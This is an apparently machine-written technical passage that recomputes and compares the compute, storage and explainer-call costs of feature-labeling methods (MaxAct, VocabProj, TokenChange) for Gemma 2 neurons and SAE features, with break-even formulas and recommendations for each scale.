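|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| VocabProj | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| TokenChange | 9.9 × 10¹³ | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |

The paper concludes that the output-side methods need 100 to 1,000 times less compute than MaxAct. The following check, which is not from the paper, uses the models' dimensions and confirms this for VocabProj but not for TokenChange.

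Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with 9,216 neurons each, or 239,616 neurons. Its residual stream has 2,304 numbers and its vocabulary about 256,000 tokens, so VocabProj needs

239,616 × 2 × 2,304 × 256,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs

The factor of 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per entry. The formula's result matches the published figure here and for the 9B model, but for the 27B model it gives 4 × 10¹⁵, twice the published value.

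The MaxAct figure also matches. Gur-Arieh and colleagues count 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, and the 2B model has about 2.03 billion parameters outside its embeddings. For 3.2 million tokens, that comes to 3.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. However, 6 FLOPs per parameter is the usual estimate for training, which includes a backward pass. Collecting activations needs only the forward pass, for which *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* uses 2 FLOPs per parameter. At that rate, MaxAct needs 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, about 46 times as many as VocabProj rather than 140.

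The TokenChange figure is much too low for a whole set of neurons. At 6 FLOPs per parameter, 9.9 × 10¹³ FLOPs pays for only about 8,100 tokens in total, or one token for every 30 neurons. But each neuron needs its own amplified run, and the experiments used 32 prompts of 32 tokens:

239,616 × 1,024 ≈ 245 million tokens

This is about 77 times as many tokens as the MaxAct corpus. At the paper's rate, processing them takes 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, about 30,000 times the published figure. Of the three methods, TokenChange therefore uses the most compute, not the least, to run the studied model for every neuron.

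The paper gives no token count that explains the difference. Two runs on 32 prompts of 128 tokens would total 8,192 tokens, which fits the figures for all three models, so the estimate may cover just one feature. This is a guess, and the experiments used a different prompt length. The paper says the output-side methods need at most two inference passes, which is correct for a single feature. For 239,616 neurons, TokenChange needs one normal run plus an amplified run for each neuron.

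Processing many features in one batch uses the hardware more efficiently but doesn't reduce the number of tokens. Amplifying several features in the same text would reduce that number, but would also mix their effects.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues are also only partly right that SAE features require roughly ten times as much compute and leave the relative differences between methods unchanged. SAEs with 65,536 features on each of the 26 layers have about seven times as many features in total as the model has neurons, so VocabProj and TokenChange need about seven times as much compute. MaxAct still needs only one pass over the corpus, and running all the encoders raises the compute for that pass to about three times that of the forward pass alone. Larger dictionaries therefore favor MaxAct on this measure.

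### The break-even point

One pass over a corpus provides activations for every feature at once, whereas TokenChange costs the same amount for each additional feature. If the corpus has C tokens and each feature needs A amplified tokens, the two methods cost the same for

n = C / A

features. With 3.2 million corpus tokens and 1,024 amplified tokens, n is 3,125. TokenChange needs less compute below that number and more above it. With the ten-million-token corpus that Paulo and colleagues use, the break-even point is about 9,800 features, so a dictionary of 16,000 is already past it.

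The comparison depends heavily on the size of the corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compare their methods with running all of The Pile, and put the difference at seven to eight orders of magnitude. At about four bytes per token, The Pile's 800 gigabytes contain roughly 200 billion tokens. MaxAct would need about 800 times as many tokens as TokenChange to cover that corpus, even if TokenChange used an amplified run for every neuron. But a labeling project rarely needs so much text, so the smaller samples are the fairer comparison.

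The formula also applies to methods that summarize generated text. The next table includes only the tokens generated under amplification. It leaves out the prompt tokens the model reads, which add to these numbers, and the normal texts, which add little because all the features can share them.

| Evidence for each feature | Amplified tokens | Break-even, 3.2 million tokens | Break-even, 10 million tokens |
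|---|---|---|---|
| TokenChange, 32 prompts of 32 tokens | 1,024 | 3,125 | 9,766 |
| Three short prompts at four strengths, 25 tokens each | 300 | 10,667 | 33,333 |
| Ten answers of 128 tokens | 1,280 | 2,500 | 7,813 |
| Ten answers plus 128 test answers of the same length | 17,664 | 181 | 566 |

Ten paired answers take only slightly more computation than TokenChange. Testing the label on many new instructions, as Hiramatsu and colleagues do, multiplies the computation by about 14. A researcher with thousands of candidates can avoid most of that increase by testing each label on ten or twenty instructions first and using all 128 only for the labels that pass.

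The intervention procedure of Paulo and colleagues never takes less computation than the corpus pass, because it needs that pass to find its prompts. It adds little work, since amplification begins at the last token of each prompt and the model can reuse its computations for the earlier tokens. After the model has read the ten prompts for the explainer, it needs only ten more single-token predictions to produce the amplified evidence.

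### Savings and extra costs

Amplifying a feature changes nothing in the layers before it, so for TokenChange, a researcher can save the residual stream at the feature's layer during the normal run and start every amplified run from the saved vectors. Saving 1,024 vectors takes about 5 megabytes per layer in Gemma 2 2B. If the neurons are spread evenly over the layers, reusing these vectors roughly halves the compute and doubles the break-even point to about 6,250.

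For features that all come from layer ℓ of a model with L layers, MaxAct can also stop early, because it needs only the layers up to the feature. The break-even point becomes

n = (C / A) × ℓ / (L − ℓ)

With the 3.2-million-token sample, this gives about 740 features at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, 3,125 at layer 13 and 10,400 at layer 20. So TokenChange takes the most compute in the early layers, where it is most useful as a replacement for VocabProj.

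The same shortcut helps much less with generated text. The model can reuse saved early-layer computations when it processes the prompt, but each new token has to go through all the layers.

Unlike MaxAct, TokenChange also has to calculate logits. In Gemma 2 2B, multiplying by the unembedding adds about 29 percent to the computation for each token. Because the unembedding is linear, most of this can be avoided by averaging the normalized vectors over all 1,024 positions and multiplying only the average. This gives the average change in the logits before Gemma 2 applies a function that limits their size, which should be close enough for ranking tokens.

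Finding the right strength can take more compute than the measurement. If a bisection takes five steps and each step uses all the TokenChange prompts, it uses 5,120 tokens per feature and the break-even point falls from 3,125 to 625. Measuring the KL divergence on a single next-token prediction, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do, avoids most of this computation because the full set of prompts is then needed only at the final strength.

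### Storage and retrieval

MaxAct has to record where each feature was active. Saving every activation of Gemma 2 2B's neurons on 3.2 million tokens would take about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per value. Saving only the location and strength of the 40 passages that activate each neuron most strongly takes roughly 100 megabytes. The shorter list is enough to write labels from the strongest activations, but not to sample from every level of activation later.

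SAE features take much less space because most of their activations are zero. With at most 60 active features per token, a ten-million-token corpus produces up to 600 million non-zero values per layer. Storing each value with its feature number takes six bytes, for a total of up to 3.6 gigabytes per layer. Saving all of them is therefore practical, and lets researchers draw new samples later without running the model again.

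According to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, aggregating and sorting activations generally takes few resources compared with running the model. This seems right for language models too, as long as the activations are sparse or the researcher discards most of them during the run.

VocabProj stores nothing beyond its token lists. TokenChange also needs the average normal logit of each token, which takes about a megabyte to store. Checking whether a token's logit changes consistently across contexts requires the normal logits at every position, which take about 500 megabytes for 1,024 positions.

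### Calls to the explainer

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 (about $870 per million) or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues later estimated that their procedure would cost $200 per million explanations with Llama 3.1 70B.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and the $200 is hard to reconcile with the other prices in the same paper. The cost of scoring with Llama 70B implies a price of about $0.34 per million tokens. Each explanation uses 40 passages of 32 tokens, or 1,280 tokens, so a million explanations would cost about $440 at that price, not counting any instructions.

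Token counts are a better basis for a new estimate. If an explainer model costs p dollars per million input tokens, a million explanations, each based on 1,280 tokens of activating passages, cost 1,280p dollars, plus the cost of the instructions and the written answers. A VocabProj prompt contains 100 vocabulary tokens and a TokenChange prompt contains 40. With instructions and separators, either should fit in about 300 tokens. Ten pairs of 128-token answers take up about 2,560 tokens, twice as many as the activating passages.

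These differences matter because a large explainer needs more compute than everything else combined. The next table gives rough compute estimates for all the neurons in Gemma 2 2B, with a 70-billion-parameter explainer. It counts 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token and leaves out the instructions in the MaxAct prompt.

| Method | Running the studied model | Running the explainer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
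| MaxAct, 40 passages | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| VocabProj | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| TokenChange | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |

TokenChange costs far more than MaxAct in the first column but about a quarter as much in total, because its prompts are shorter. This advantage disappears if the studied model is about as large as the explainer, because the amplified runs then cancel out the savings from shorter prompts.

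The cost comparison also depends on the length of the MaxAct prompt. Paulo and colleagues found that using 10 passages instead of 40 lowered the median detection score only from 0.74 to 0.71. With 10 passages, MaxAct and TokenChange would have similar total costs. A smaller explainer also reduces the cost. Replacing Llama 70B with the 8B version lowered the score to 0.70, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.75. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made it much slower without a significant improvement.

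For images, steering takes less computation than using top images, however many features are described. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* gives the model one blank image per feature, while the method based on top images needs five, as well as an initial pass over the whole collection. The paper's estimate for Gemma 3 uses 4,096 tokens per image, so the four extra images add about 16,000 tokens per feature. The hybrid method takes about as much computation as using top images alone.

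Checking labels can cost much more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues give these estimates for testing 100,000 labels on 100 passages each:

| Test | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

*Simulation* is the token-by-token test from the original OpenAI study. A test based on text embeddings costs about $50 per 100,000 features but agrees less well with human ratings. Even detection with Llama costs about 29 times the $200 for writing the same number of labels. About 70 percent of the detection input is the same in every call, so it could cost much less with a provider that discounts repeated text.

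The output test's judge gets at most 900 tokens (36 texts of up to 25 tokens each), compared with 17,000 for detection. The studied model has to generate these texts, but each feature's 12 texts can also serve as comparisons for other features.

### Choosing a method at each scale

For one feature in Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj takes about 1.2 billion FLOPs, less than running the model on a single token. TokenChange takes two runs of 1,024 tokens. Both take so little compute that there is little reason to skip either, and ten paired answers are feasible too. A new corpus pass would waste compute unless the goal is to find out what activates the feature and no public activation data exist. For a feature on Neuronpedia, the passages are already available, so no new pass is needed.

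For a few hundred candidates, the output-side methods still need less compute. Running TokenChange on 300 features takes about 307,000 tokens, a tenth of Neuronpedia's sample. Testing all 300 on 128 answers each would take up to 4.9 million tokens. A sensible approach is therefore to narrow down the candidates with VocabProj and TokenChange, then run the longer tests only on features that someone intends to steer with.

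For a whole dictionary, the corpus pass is the least compute-intensive way to get evidence about inputs, and VocabProj adds evidence about outputs with almost no extra compute. Running TokenChange on 131,072 features would take 134 million tokens, about 13 times the ten-million-token corpus. With a small studied model and a large explainer, this adds only a few percent to the compute needed for the explanations, and the better results from pooling MaxAct with TokenChange may well justify it. With a large studied model, it makes more sense to limit TokenChange to the features that VocabProj describes poorly.

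A newly trained SAE has no public activation data, so its developers have to run the corpus pass themselves. The pass is still worth running because it also identifies rare and dead features and takes little extra compute. SAEs for language models usually train on billions of tokens, so another ten million adds less than 1 percent to the total. VocabProj can provide draft labels as soon as training ends. Training a model to name features directly is worth considering only if it will label many dictionaries, because the training needs thousands of good labels.
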